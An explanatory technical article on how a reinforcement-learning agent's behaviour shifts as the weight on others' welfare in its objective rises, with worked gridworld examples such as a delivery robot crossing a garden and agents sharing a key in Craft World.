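# How an AI agent's behaviour changes as its weight on others' welfare rises, from indifference to self-sacrifice

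## What is a caring weight, and what range of behaviour does it cover?

An AI agent usually works among people, and increasingly among other AI agents, whose interests are not part of its task. Its designer can make it take account of them by adding their welfare to its objective, multiplied by a number called the caring weight. At a weight of zero, the agent ignores others. As the weight rises, it starts to accommodate them, and eventually it gives up its task for their sake or does nothing.

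In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot whose shortest route to an exit crosses a neighbour's garden. At a weight of zero on the neighbour's welfare, the robot tramples the flowers. At a weight of one, it walks round them. At a weight of ten, it builds a fence that keeps everybody else off the flowers too, though this leaves it considerably worse off. The simulation was a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Much of the founding work on caring weights, from 2018 to 2022, used simulations of about this size. They are very different from the AI agents of 2026, but Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) argue in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that such simple environments limit the confounding factors in an experiment.

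### The weighted objective

Researchers mostly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that may be positive or negative. A common scheme subtracts one point per step to discourage delay, and sometimes adds a one-time reward for reaching the goal. The sum of the rewards over a whole task is the agent's return. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

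Call the agent's own return R: everything it collects for its assigned task, with the step costs subtracted. An ordinary agent maximises R alone. An agent with a caring weight maximises

R + w × W

where W is the welfare of the others and w is the weight. The weight acts as an exchange rate. It is the number of units of its own return that the agent will give up for one unit of others' welfare. At w = 3 the agent accepts a loss of two to bring a bystander (someone its actions affect, but whose interests are not part of its task) a gain of one. It refuses a loss of four for the same gain.

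Alamdari and colleagues use two numbers, α₁ and α₂, which they call caring coefficients. At every step their agent receives α₁ times its ordinary reward. On the last step it also receives α₂ times an estimate of how well the others will fare afterwards. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total is α₁R + α₂W, or α₁ × (R + (α₂/α₁)W). Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only the ratio α₂/α₁, which is w, affects which policy is best. For example, coefficients of 2 and 6 give the same best policy as 1 and 3. In a variant where the agent tries to leave others able to carry out their own tasks, they describe α₂, with α₁ held fixed, as a "budget", meaning the amount of negative reward the agent will accept to keep such a task possible.

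Designers have more to decide about W than about w. Alamdari and colleagues start with several guesses, each with a probability, about the return others could still get from the state in which the agent leaves the world. They try three ways of reducing these guesses to one number. W can be the average, the worst case, or a penalty for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, with no reward for leaving them better off. Under the third rule, no weight gives the agent a reason to improve on the starting state, so the choice of W partly determines the range of behaviour before designers pick a weight.

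Other designs make the agent work out W itself. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the agent imagines trading places with the other party and estimates what the new position would be worth to it. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happening to others, because outside a simulation it can't observe their rewards directly.

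### One weight, several notations

Some papers express the same quantity as an angle, φ, instead of a pair of coefficients. The angle comes from the psychology of social value orientation, the study of how people weigh their own payoff against another person's. *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a 2019 meta-analysis, traces it to a 1973 paper by Griesinger and Livingston. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used the angle to predict whether an oncoming driver will brake for a car that is waiting to turn. They multiply a driver's own reward by cos φ and the other driver's by sin φ, so the weight on the other driver's reward divided by the weight on the driver's own is tan φ.

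Bussmann and colleagues instead split the objective between the agent's own value, weighted by a "selfishness" share β, and the other's value, weighted by 1 − β. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the simplest notation, a single multiplier on others' rewards.

| Notation | Objective | Caring weight | w = 0 | w = 1 | w infinite | Example |
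|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coefficients | α₁ × own + α₂ × others' | w = α₂/α₁ | α₂ = 0 | α₂ = α₁ | α₁ = 0 | Alamdari and colleagues |
| Angle | cos φ × own + sin φ × others' | w = tan φ | φ = 0° | φ = 45° | φ = 90° | Schwarting and colleagues |
| Selfishness share | β × own + (1 − β) × others' | w = (1 − β)/β | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | Bussmann and colleagues |
| Single multiplier | own + w × others' | w itself | 0 | 1 | no finite value | Villin and Dimitrakakis |

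At w = 1 the agent counts a unit of welfare the same whoever receives it, so it maximises total welfare. At an infinite weight its own return no longer counts in the objective, and it performs its task only if the task serves others.

The scales space the same weights very differently. The fence-building robot's weight of 10 corresponds to an angle of about 84° and a selfishness share of about 0.09. Doubling that weight to 20 increases the angle by less than three degrees. A graph with evenly spaced angles therefore crowds together the high weights at which self-sacrifice tends to appear.

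When there is more than one bystander, it also matters whether W is a sum or an average. Villin and Dimitrakakis multiply the average reward of the others, so in a group of five, an agent with a multiplier of 1 gives each of the other four members a quarter of the weight it gives itself. To weight everyone in a group of n equally, including itself, the agent needs a multiplier of n − 1.

The letter a paper uses for its weight doesn't show whether a higher value means more caring. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses α for the selfish share, so 1 is completely selfish and 0 is completely selfless. It also adds a preference for equal outcomes, so the exchange rate varies. The rate equals (1 − α)/α when both parties have earned the same, rises when the other has earned less than the agent, and falls when the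 other has earned more. A single w describes these agents only when the fairness preference is switched off.

The angle causes the most trouble, because three other uses of it look the same on the page and do not convert by the tangent:

- In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), the angle is a target for how rewards should divide between an agent and its group, and the agent loses reward for missing the target. An agent aiming at an even split may pass up a free gain for others because it would upset the split. It has no fixed exchange rate at all. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) switches to the cosine-and-sine form, and there the conversion holds.
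- Mohamed and colleagues keep the agent's own reward at full strength and add the angle term on top, scaled by a further constant α. In the version that acts on policy updates, the agent's own side gets a coefficient of 1 + α cos φ and the others' side α sin φ. With α = 1, an angle of 45° then gives a ratio of about 0.41 where the table gives 1, and 90° gives 1 where the table gives infinity.
- Psychologists measure the angle in people by asking them to divide money. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, set six such choices and compute an angle from the average amounts that a person keeps and gives. The six choices cover the circle unevenly, so somebody who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.39°, not 90°. Taking the tangent would turn a perfect altruist into a person with a weight of 1.8.

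Most people fall in the middle of the range. Across the three measures that Murphy and colleagues compared, about 59 per cent of participants were prosocial, which roughly means they gave others' welfare equal weight to their own, and about 35 per cent were individualistic.

A weight can also be negative, which means the agent bears others ill will. It gains when they lose, and will give up some of its own welfare to make them lose. Schwarting and colleagues place the competitive driver, who wants to come out ahead, at −45°, which is w = −1. Villin and Dimitrakakis, who build on an "altruism scale" that Sawyer proposed in psychology, mark the same value as the point where an agent values harm to others as much as its own welfare. If every member of a group has that weight, the group is playing a zero-sum game. A selfishness share between 0 and 1 can't represent ill will, but two coefficients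 can, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that somebody could use them to build an agent that deliberately makes others worse off.

### Four kinds of behaviour

An agent is indifferent when w = 0, or when w is positive but too small to change its choices. An indifferent agent can do harm without being hostile. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot gains nothing from breaking the vase, but breaking it doesn't reduce its reward either, so it will take the straight path if that saves a single step. A designer could add penalties for damaging vases, electrical sockets and walls, but would still have left something out. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that vacuums the cat.

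Such side effects (changes that the task did not call for and its reward does not count) may be bad more often than good. Amodei and colleagues point out that the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want, so a disruption is likely to move it away from that.

From here on, "cooperation" means that the agent still completes its task but accepts a lower return so that others fare better. The detour round the garden is one example. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes another, a hypothetical robot chef that cleans up a student kitchen after cooking and leaves some milk for the next person. Other writers often use the term more loosely. Schwarting and colleagues call any action cooperative if it improves the outcome for everyone, so even two entirely selfish drivers can cooperate under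 their definition.

Self-sacrifice means giving up much of one's own return, or the task itself, for others. The others need not gain more than the agent loses, and at weights above 1 they may well gain less. For example, an agent with w = 10 will give up nine units of its own return to give others one. There is no sharp line between self-sacrifice and cooperation, because "much" is a matter of degree. Self-sacrifice also occurs outside gridworlds. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that language-model agents sometimes give up their own queued computing jobs to let another agent run.

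Inaction means leaving the task undone because every way of doing it scores below zero under the weighted objective. Suppose that reaching the exit is worth 10 to the robot, that every route crosses somebody's garden and does 20 units of harm, and that waiting scores zero. At any weight above one half, the robot's best choice is to stay where it is. It avoids harming its neighbours but does nothing else for them, whereas a self-sacrificing agent gives up return to make others better off.

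An agent that does nothing may keep bystanders safe and still perform poorly. Leike and colleagues graded their agents on a hidden score that covered both the task and its safety, and noted that an inactive agent can score lower than one that finishes the task unsafely. In their box-pushing environment, an agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for pushing the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. An agent that idles for all 100 steps scores −100, while one that traps the box but reaches the goal in a few steps scores well above zero.

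An impact penalty can also lead to inaction, because it lowers an agent's score for each unit of change the agent makes to its environment, regardless of whom the change affects. Mending a neighbour's gate would lower a robot's score under an impact penalty, while a caring weight would raise it. Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and remark that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

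## Why does behaviour change in jumps, and where do the jumps fall?

An agent that maximises R + w × W follows one plan over a range of weights, then switches to another, so a small increase in w doesn't always change its behaviour. The weight at which it switches is called a transition point, and it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The switching rule

Compare two plans, A and B. Plan B costs the agent c more than plan A and leaves others better off by b. Moving from A to B therefore changes the weighted objective by

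w × b − c

This is negative when w is below c/b, so the agent follows A, and positive when w is above c/b, so it follows B. The robot that stayed put at any weight above one half gave up 10 units of return to spare its neighbours 20 units of harm, so its c/b was 10/20. If B gives up no return, c/b is zero and any positive weight is enough for the agent to follow B. The rule also reproduces the two transition points that Alamdari and colleagues worked out by hand for Craft World, a gridworld in which two agents share a key.

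Biologists call this inequality Hamilton's rule. A behaviour that lowers one individual's reproductive success by c and raises another's by b spreads when r × b is greater than c, where r is their genetic relatedness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, using simulated foraging robots that evolved over many generations. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the result as a quantitative confirmation.

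Behaviour changes in jumps because the agent has a limited number of plans to choose from. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) shows that for any fixed weights, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every policy that randomises. An environment with finitely many situations and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so as w rises smoothly, the agent can only keep its current policy or switch to another.

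*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes one of the simplest cases. An agent moves along a line, and its reward is its position multiplied by a constant. It should go right if the constant is positive and left if it is negative, so the best direction changes only when the constant crosses zero.

### Four plans for one robot

Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route crosses a neighbour's garden. It can ignore the neighbour and drive across. It can take a detour. It can take the detour and also stop to do some weeding, which makes it late. Or it can abandon the delivery and spend the day working on the garden. The numbers below are invented.

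| Plan | Own return | Others' welfare | Score at weight w | Best when | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 10 | −20 | 10 − 20w | w is below 0.1 | −10 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 8 | w is between 0.1 and 2 | 8 |
| Partial help | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2w | never | 5 |
| Abandon the task to help | −2 | 5 | −2 + 5w | w is above 2 | 3 |

At a weight of zero, the robot ignores the neighbour. Each other plan becomes better than ignoring the neighbour once the weight passes the plan's extra loss to the robot divided by its extra benefit to the neighbour. This ratio is 2/20, or 0.1, for the detour; 7/22, or about 0.32, for partial help; and 12/25, or 0.48, for abandoning the task. The detour has the lowest ratio, so the robot switches to it first, at a weight of 0.1.

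Compared with the detour, partial help means the robot gives up 5 more and others gain 2 more, a ratio of 2.5. If it abandons the task, it gives up 10 more and others gain 5 more, a ratio of 2. The robot therefore switches straight from the detour to abandoning its task, at w = 2. On the angle scale, the two switches fall at about 6° and 63°.

Above a weight of 2, the agent's behaviour stops changing, because no plan does more for the neighbour than the one it already follows. Any environment with finitely many policies has a last transition point like this one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a related result for agents that must follow norms: if at least one fully ethical policy exists, some finite weight on ethical behaviour makes every best policy ethical.

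Even a small gridworld offers far more than four plans. With 100 cells and four moves in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, but a designer doesn't have to compare them all. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), lists an environment's states, the actions available in each, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that if the agent may start in any state, then for almost all rewards and probabilities, two policies on either side of a transition point choose different actions in only one state.

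In the 100-cell gridworld, each policy has only 300 neighbours of this kind, because each cell offers three alternative moves. A designer can start with the best policy for a very low weight, compute c/b for each neighbour that leaves others better off, move to the one with the lowest ratio, and repeat. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for tasks that never end, where the agent is judged by its average cost per step.

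A change of action in one state can still have large effects. If the robot turns left at a junction where it used to turn right, it spends the rest of the day somewhere else.

### As the weight rises, others never lose and the agent never gains

Two lines of algebra show which way each switch must go. Let A be the best policy at a weight w₁, and B the best policy at a higher weight w₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

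R_A + w₁W_A ≥ R_B + w₁W_B

R_B + w₂W_B ≥ R_A + w₂W_A

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (w₂ − w₁)(W_B − W_A) ≥ 0. Since w₂ > w₁, W_B is at least as large as W_A, so others' welfare never falls as the weight rises. The first line then gives R_A − R_B ≥ w₁(W_B − W_A). The right side is zero or more, so the agent's own return never rises.

The second conclusion holds only for weights of zero or above. When the weight is negative, raising it towards zero still never leaves others worse off, but it can increase the agent's own return, because the agent stops giving up some of that return to hurt them. Its own return is therefore highest at w = 0.

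The proof holds in any environment, provided the agent finds the best policy at each weight and W keeps the same meaning throughout. If others do worse at a higher weight in an experiment, either the agent has failed to find its best policy or the W in its objective differs from what the others receive.

Everett (1963) proved a closely related result in operations research. His paper, *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, allocates scarce resources by subtracting a penalty for each unit used, much as a caring weight penalises an agent for harm. As Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) restate his theorem in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, a solution that is best under some set of penalties is also the best of all solutions that use no more of the resources. So if a plan is best for a caring agent at some positive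 weight, it has the highest own return of any plan that leaves others at least as well off.

### The best score has corners where behaviour jumps

Each plan's score, plotted against w, is a straight line that starts at the plan's own return R when w is zero and has slope W. At any weight, the agent gets the highest of these scores. In the example, this best score falls from 10 to 8 as w goes from 0 to 0.1, stays at 8 until w reaches 2, and then rises by 5 for every unit of weight.

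A curve of this kind is piecewise linear, meaning it is made of straight segments. It is also convex, because at each corner it switches to a line with a higher slope. Roijers and colleagues describe the same shape for Markov decision processes in general, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best value is convex in the weights for any number of objectives.

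The corners of the curve are the transition points. The slope of each segment is others' welfare under the plan the agent follows there, and extending the segment back to w = 0 gives the agent's own return under that plan. So a designer who knows the curve can work out when the agent switches plans, and the agent's return and others' welfare under each plan it chooses, but not under the plans it never chooses.

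The best weighted score stays at 8 as w crosses 2, but the neighbour's welfare jumps from 0 to 5 and the robot's own return drops from 8 to −2. A designer who watched only the weighted score would not notice that the robot had stopped making deliveries.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning and applies it to language models. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The best policy can still jump, because where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the agent from one to the other.

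### Plans that no weight selects

The robot never chooses partial help, although no other plan is better for both the robot and the neighbour. Partial help does more for the neighbour than the detour does, and it sets the robot back less than abandoning the task does. But it scores higher than the detour only at weights above 2.5, and higher than abandoning the task only at weights below about 1.67, and no weight meets both conditions. It comes closest to being best at w = 2, where it scores 7 and the other two plans each score 8.

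Researchers who study decisions with several objectives distinguish two sets of plans. The Pareto front contains every plan that can't be improved on for one party without making the other worse off, and all four of the robot's plans are on it. The convex hull, as this literature uses the term, contains only the plans that are best at some weight. If we plot each plan as a dot, with the robot's own return on one axis and others' welfare on the other, and stretch a string round the outside, only plans that touch the string can be best at some caring weight. Partial help lies inside the string, so the robot won't choose it at any weight.

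Roijers and colleagues illustrate the gap with a mining company that can choose among three sites. One yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and the third yields both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site, for instance because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if its total yield is low enough, no pair of prices for the two minerals makes it the most valuable site.

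Such gaps can be large. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine chooses between nearby treasures and more valuable ones that take longer to reach. In their version, ten treasures are on the Pareto front, but the eight in the middle lie inside the string. Across 11 different weightings, the agents found only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the most distant one. Pareto Q-learning, a method that learns many trade-offs at once without adding the objectives together, found nine.

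A designer who wants something like partial help from the robot could let it randomise. If it takes the detour with probability 0.6 and abandons its task with probability 0.4, its own expected return is 4 and the neighbour's expected welfare is 2. That is as good for the neighbour as partial help and better for the robot. Luo and Pappas show that a mixture of two adjacent policies has to randomise in only one state. The robot could also alternate, making its deliveries on three days out of five and gardening on the other two.

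Roijers and colleagues point out, however, that randomising may be inappropriate when, for example, a policy decides a patient's treatment. A caring weight also gives the robot no reason to mix its plans. At exactly w = 2, every mixture of the detour and abandonment scores 8, and at any other weight one of the two pure plans scores higher than any mixture.

The alternative is an objective that isn't a weighted sum. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compared the two approaches in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, harmless creatures such as cows are easy food, and the agent should farm instead of killing them. Some agents received a weighted penalty for each kill. Others were allowed one kill per episode (one run of the game), and their return stopped counting once they exceeded that limit.

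Agents with the budget killed more than one creature in 0.4 per cent of about 2,400 episodes. Among agents with the weighted penalty, those with the closest average return did so in 13.8 per cent, although they earned slightly more (35.3 against 34.2). A weighted sum can't express such a limit, because it lets good episodes make up for bad ones. Singh and colleagues argue that harm shouldn't be treated this way, since a creature killed in one episode doesn't benefit from good conduct in another.

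### Why total welfare peaks at w = 1

At w = 1 the agent maximises R + W, so no other weight can produce a higher sum of both parties' returns.

When the agent switches, it loses c and others gain b, so the sum changes by b − c. Under the switching rule, this happens at w = c/b, so the change equals b × (1 − w). Every switch at a weight below 1 therefore raises the sum, because others gain more than the agent loses, and every switch at a weight above 1 lowers it. In the robot's case, the sum rises from −10 to 8 at the first transition point and falls to 3 at the second.

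A range of weights usually gives the best total. For the robot, any weight between 0.1 and 2 does so, and a designer who aims for 1 can therefore miss by a wide margin without lowering the total. The width of the range depends entirely on which plans are available. If another plan had given the neighbour 5 more units than the detour at a loss of 5.5, the robot would have switched to it at a weight of 1.1.

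A designer could still have good reasons to choose a weight above 1, such as a belief that people who never agreed to have a robot around deserve priority over its task. But somebody presumably wants the delivery, and that person bears the loss when the robot gives up 10 units of return to bring the neighbour 5.

### What moves a transition point

This assumes that the agent estimates others' welfare correctly. If the robot believed that driving across the garden did 10 units of harm instead of 20, it would keep driving across until w reached 0.2. An agent that doubles every figure for others' welfare behaves as if its weight had doubled. Errors that differ between plans can also change which plans the agent skips. If the robot believed that partial help was worth 3 to the neighbour instead of 2, it would choose it at every weight between about 1.67 and 2.5.

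The peak's position at w = 1 also depends on measuring the neighbour's welfare and the robot's return in the same unit. If the designer recorded the welfare in cents and the return in dollars, both transition points would be 100 times smaller, at 0.001 and 0.02, and a robot with a weight of 1 would abandon its task. Li and colleagues warn that a reward on a much larger scale than the others may dominate even when its weight is small. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could use the caring coefficients to correct for such differences, but add that the right values may be hard to determine.

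Finally, the rule treats the behaviour of others as fixed. Alamdari and colleagues explicitly assume that only the caring agent learns and everyone else follows an existing policy. If others adjust to what the agent does, b and c depend on their responses.

Under these assumptions, if a plan does harm h with probability p, avoiding the plan brings an expected benefit of p × h, so the agent starts to avoid it when its weight on others' welfare reaches c/(p × h). The agent therefore needs a higher weight to avoid a less likely harm. If n bystanders each face the same risk and W is the sum of their welfare, the transition point is divided by n.

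If W is an average, the number of bystanders doesn't affect the transition point when everyone faces the same harm. When only one person in the group faces it, the transition point rises in proportion to the group's size.

Others often benefit some time after the agent takes its loss, and discounting then raises the weight at which the agent switches. A reward that arrives k steps later counts for only γᵏ of its value, so if others benefit k steps after the loss, the agent switches at a weight of c/(γᵏ × b). With the discount factor of 0.99 that Singh and colleagues used in most of their training, a delay of 70 steps roughly doubles the weight an agent needs. With the 0.9 that Shah and Jeewa used for Deep-Sea Treasure, a delay of seven steps has about the same effect.

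To see the size of these effects, suppose that the robot can only drive across the garden or take the detour:

| Situation (the detour costs 2) | Robot takes the detour above |
|---|---|
| Certain harm of 20 to one bystander | w = 0.1 |
| The same harm with a probability of 10 per cent | w = 1 |
| The same harm with a probability of 1 per cent | w = 10 |
| Certain harm of 20 to each of five bystanders, W is the sum | w = 0.02 |
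| Certain harm of 20 to one of five bystanders, W is the average | w = 0.5 |
| Certain harm of 20, 70 steps later, γ = 0.99 | w = 0.2 (approximately) |

If all four plans were available, a robot facing the 1 per cent risk would never take the detour. It would drive across the garden until w reached about 2.3 and then abandon its task, because a day's gardening would benefit the neighbour far more than avoiding such a small risk.

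Discounting also gives an agent a reason to delay finishing when it would leave others badly off, because a later penalty counts for less. In Alamdari and colleagues' design, the agent receives its reward for others' welfare only when it finishes, so it might avoid the penalty by never finishing. They prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step reduces the agent's total reward, and the agent always has some way to finish.

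### How jumps turn into slopes

Trained agents don't always change as abruptly as the theory suggests. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents with no penalty killed at least one harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes. With a weight of 0.1 they did so in 76 per cent, and at the highest weights almost never. A kill was worth about 2.5 units of return and carried a penalty of 10 times the weight, so under the switching rule agents should stop killing at a weight of about 0.25. At a weight of 0.1 the penalty was only 1, so an agent that gained 2.5 from every kill would have carried on as before, but kills per step fell by more than half.

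This is probably because kills aren't all worth the same. Singh and colleagues found that the first kill of an episode accounted for most of the temptation. Later kills that gained the agent less than 1 unit would no longer have been worth the penalty, but the first usually still was. When an agent faces many situations, each with its own c/b, a series of small jumps can look like gradual change.

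Deliberate randomness smooths behaviour too. Designers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for unpredictability that encourages an agent to keep trying different actions. Xu shows that the best policy then changes gradually as rewards change, at the price of sometimes choosing worse actions. If an agent picks whole plans in this way, the odds of plan B against plan A are

exp((w × b − c)/T)

where T, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. The odds are still even at w = c/b. The slope is steeper when b is large, so an agent moves more sharply between plans that make a big difference to others.

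At a temperature T of 1, the delivery robot abandons its task 7 per cent of the time at w = 1.5, 42 per cent at w = 2 and 86 per cent at w = 2.5. At w = 2 it also chooses partial help 16 per cent of the time, which it would never do without the randomness. Others' expected welfare still can't fall as the weight rises, because it grows at a rate equal to the variance of their welfare, W, divided by T. But the agent's own expected return may now rise over some ranges of w, since a higher weight also makes random mistakes that hurt both parties less likely.

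Imperfect training has a similar effect. Near a transition point, the two best plans have almost the same score, so a small error in the agent's estimates can change which one it chooses, and two training runs at the same weight may end with different plans. The result can also depend on when training stops. Shah and Jeewa's weighted-sum agents found some solutions partway through training and later lost them.

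Averages over several runs can therefore mislead. If the robot learned to take the detour in half of the runs at w = 2 and to abandon its task in the other half, its own return would average 3 and the neighbour's welfare 2.5. Those averages would look like partial help, which the robot would not have learned in any run.

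## What did considerate agents do as the weight rose?

Alamdari and colleagues trained an agent at about 700 caring weights and recorded how it and the next agent to use the same environment fared. At a weight of zero, the agent left with the only key. At low weights it put the key back, and at high weights it also carried building materials to the factory for the next agent.

### The considerate reward

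In this design the agent works alone, and others use the environment after it has finished, so its effect on them depends on the state it leaves behind. It judges that state with value functions, which give the return that somebody can expect from each state onward. For a worker who needs a key, the value is high when the key is hanging by the door and very low when the key is gone.

The agent's guesses about others' welfare take the form of a set of possible value functions, V, each with a probability, P(V). The set can describe several people or several possibilities for one person. The caring term enters on the last step, when the agent receives

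α₁ × ordinary reward + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind, γ is the discount factor and F turns the value functions into a single number. Alamdari and colleagues show the difference between their three versions of F with six agents who all want to play with the same doll. Each enters by its own door. The first agent plays with the doll and then decides where to leave it for the others.

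| Version | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | the sum of P(V) × V(s′) | as near as possible to most of the others |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) that has a probability above zero | where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only | the sum of P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state | where it found it |

All three placements come from the same weight, α₂ = 10 with α₁ = 1. Under the third version, the agent leaves the doll where it is because moving it anywhere would hurt the sixth agent, and the gains to the other four would add nothing to its reward. An agent with no caring term takes the doll with it.

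The losses-only version has a loophole. It caps each value function at its starting level, so a gain under one can't make up for a loss under another. But a single value function may describe a whole group, or a person with several interests. The agent could then do some harm and just enough good to cancel it, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 preprint of their paper.

In most of the experiments, the agent knows the others' value function for certain, nothing happens by chance, and γ is 1. The switching rule assumes nearly the same conditions, so the agent's behaviour should change when its weight on others' welfare reaches c/b.

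### Craft World

Craft World is a gridworld with a toolshed, a shop for materials and a factory. An agent must collect wood, a hammer and a key, go to the factory, make a box and leave. There is only one key, and an agent can put it down in only two places. An agent loses 1 point for every step. A second agent then enters with the same task and considers only its own return.

The first agent can help the second by returning the key instead of leaving with it, and by choosing the storage place nearer to the door the second agent will enter through. It can also bring a spare hammer and spare wood to the factory, which saves the second agent the trip, but the first agent loses an extra 12 points if it leaves the wood there.

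Alamdari and colleagues held α₁ at 1 and raised α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01, training the agent for 700,000 steps at each value. At zero, the agent left with the key and its successor could not make a box. Once the weight was positive, it dropped the key off on its way out, losing little or nothing itself. As the weight rose further, it did the larger favours too. At each change, its own return stayed level or fell and its successor's stayed level or rose, as follows from the algebra. They observed the same trend with the other versions of the reward.

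As the weight rose, the average return of the two agents rose at first and then fell. Alamdari and colleagues remark, "Too much caring does not yield maximal reward for the collective!" The average fell when the first agent started to carry materials, which lost it at least 12 points. It accepted that loss at a weight of 7 or less, so its successor must have gained at least 12/7, or about 1.7 points. The successor must also have gained less than the first agent lost, because the average fell. A favour like this can therefore be worthwhile to the first agent only at a weight above 1.

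### Two agents and one key

In another version in the preprint, both agents are in Craft World at the same time. At every step, the caring agent's reward is α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times the reward it expects the other to have received. The second agent follows a fixed routine. It takes the key if it can, collects a hammer and wood, and makes its box. If the key is gone, it waits at the storage place near the exit until somebody brings the key back.

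Alamdari and colleagues found three policies, with these returns:

| Caring weight | What the caring agent does | Its own return | Second agent's return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Makes its box and leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits while the second agent uses the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

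Returning the key lowers the caring agent's return by 1 point (from −24 to −25) and raises the other's by 90 (from −123 to −33), so the first switch comes at a weight of c/b = 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting as well lowers the caring agent's return by another 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the second switch comes at a weight of exactly 1. The agent doesn't skip the middle policy, because going straight from the first to the third would lower its return by 9 and raise the other's by 98, a ratio of about 0.09, which is higher than the 0.011 needed to start returning the key.

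The second switch doesn't change the sum, because one of the agents has to wait either way and they only exchange returns. The sum never falls in this version, however high the weight, because Alamdari and colleagues had removed the option of carrying extra materials in order to keep the number of states manageable. The fall in the earlier sweep therefore depended on the agent being able to do a particular favour, which lowered its own return by more than it raised the other agent's.

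Craft World also rules out the far end of the range. An agent can't leave until it has made a box, and it loses a point for every extra step, so no weight could have led it to abandon its task or stand idle. Without the rule about leaving, an agent would leave empty-handed at once, even at a weight of zero, because Craft World gives no reward for making a box.

To see how the restriction matters, suppose that a box earned the caring agent 30 points and that it could leave immediately without losing points. Its own return would be 5 if it made its box and returned the key, −3 if it waited its turn, and 0 if it left. The second agent would get −25 whether the caring agent waited or left, since it would have the key to itself in both cases. The caring agent would therefore never wait. It would switch from returning the key to abandoning its task at a weight of 5/8, well below the weight at which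 the real agent started to wait. If a box earned more than 33 points, waiting would be better than leaving, and the agent would not abandon its task at any weight.

### The garden

Alamdari and colleagues' garden-and-fence experiment has three agents, and the robot, agent 1, can give each a different weight. Agent 2 owns the garden and loses 20 points whenever somebody crosses it. Agent 3 comes along later, heading for the same exit as the robot. Whoever is walking loses 1 point per step, and the robot loses 50 points for the fence. The robot always gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1, and only its weight on agent 2 changes.

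The robot's two transition points lie between the tested weights of 0, 1 and 10, and the switching rule narrows them down. The detour takes d extra steps.

- Walking round costs the robot d and saves the gardener 20, so the robot starts to do it at a weight of d/20.
- The fence costs the robot another 50. It saves the gardener a further 20, because agent 3 would otherwise cross the flowers, but it forces agent 3 to walk d extra steps, which the robot counts in full. The robot therefore builds it at a weight of (50 + d)/20, or 2.5 + d/20.

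The robot took the detour at a weight of 1, so d can't be more than 20, and the fence must become worthwhile at a weight between 2.5 and 3.5. The grid is small and the detour short, so the threshold is probably only a little above 2.5. For example, a detour of four steps would put it at 2.7. A weight of 10 is several times that threshold.

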